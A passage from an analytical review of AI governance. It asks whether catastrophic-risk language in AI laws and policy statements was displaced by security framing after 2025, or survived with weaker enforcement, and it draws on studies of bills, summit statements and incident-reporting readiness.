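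However, the consensus Caroli describes is about procedure. She finds that the texts still differ on which models and harms to cover, and Europe and the American states use different main terms. Her sample includes only texts about frontier safety, so it cannot show how common such texts are. Schwab and colleagues' figures suggest that binding rules for model developers remain unusual outside the EU, the United States and China.

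### Did security and competitiveness displace it?

RUSI took this view of the 2025 Paris summit. Caroli partly agrees, writing that AI safety has "faded to the background" of official language, though state bills still contain its substance.

If security language has displaced catastrophic-risk language, the counts should show a rise in security language and a fall in catastrophic-risk language after January 2025. The high figure for security in Hung and colleagues' study is not evidence of this, because that category concerns attacks on AI systems, not national security as such. Security was also already the leading theme in the Emerging Technology Observatory's sample, nearly all of which predates January 2025. Congress has long written about AI mainly in defense acts, so much of the emphasis on security is older than the policy said to have caused it.

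The case for displacement is stronger for presidential documents and summit statements, whose wording plainly changed. Hung and colleagues' data could provide a fairer test because each document has a date. Researchers would need to compare the share of documents that mention weapons or loss of control in 2023 and 2024 with the share in 2025, separating bills from enacted laws.

### Did it survive by losing force?

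Schwab and colleagues conclude that the countries they studied "converge on form, but diverge on force". They also report the more pessimistic view of the writer Anton Leicht. He thinks that the EU's law has faltered, that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that countries without such developers should concentrate on how people use AI. If Leicht is right, catastrophic-risk terms would probably survive mostly in guidance and strategies, with few duties attached.

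Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries' readiness for frontier risks as of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The forum post *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* scores 21 laws, declarations and company policies on eight areas of risk. Only 2% of the 168 combinations of document and risk area, or about three, have both specific provisions and enforcement. The area with the highest average score is alignment and control, at about 1 out of 3. These scores are one person's, and company policies could hardly score well on public enforcement.

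These figures can't show whether catastrophic-risk language has lost force, because there are no earlier figures to compare them with. The 2024 study had already found that the EU named far more risks than it regulated. Drafting histories are better evidence of change. California and New York dropped proposed bans on dangerous releases, and the federal reporting duties ended when Biden's order was revoked. But no state had a law on catastrophic risk from AI in 2023, and three do now. The language is therefore weaker than legislators first proposed, but it has more legal force than it did when the debate began.

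Leicht's prediction about enforcement is easier to test, because the European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic could lead to the first case.
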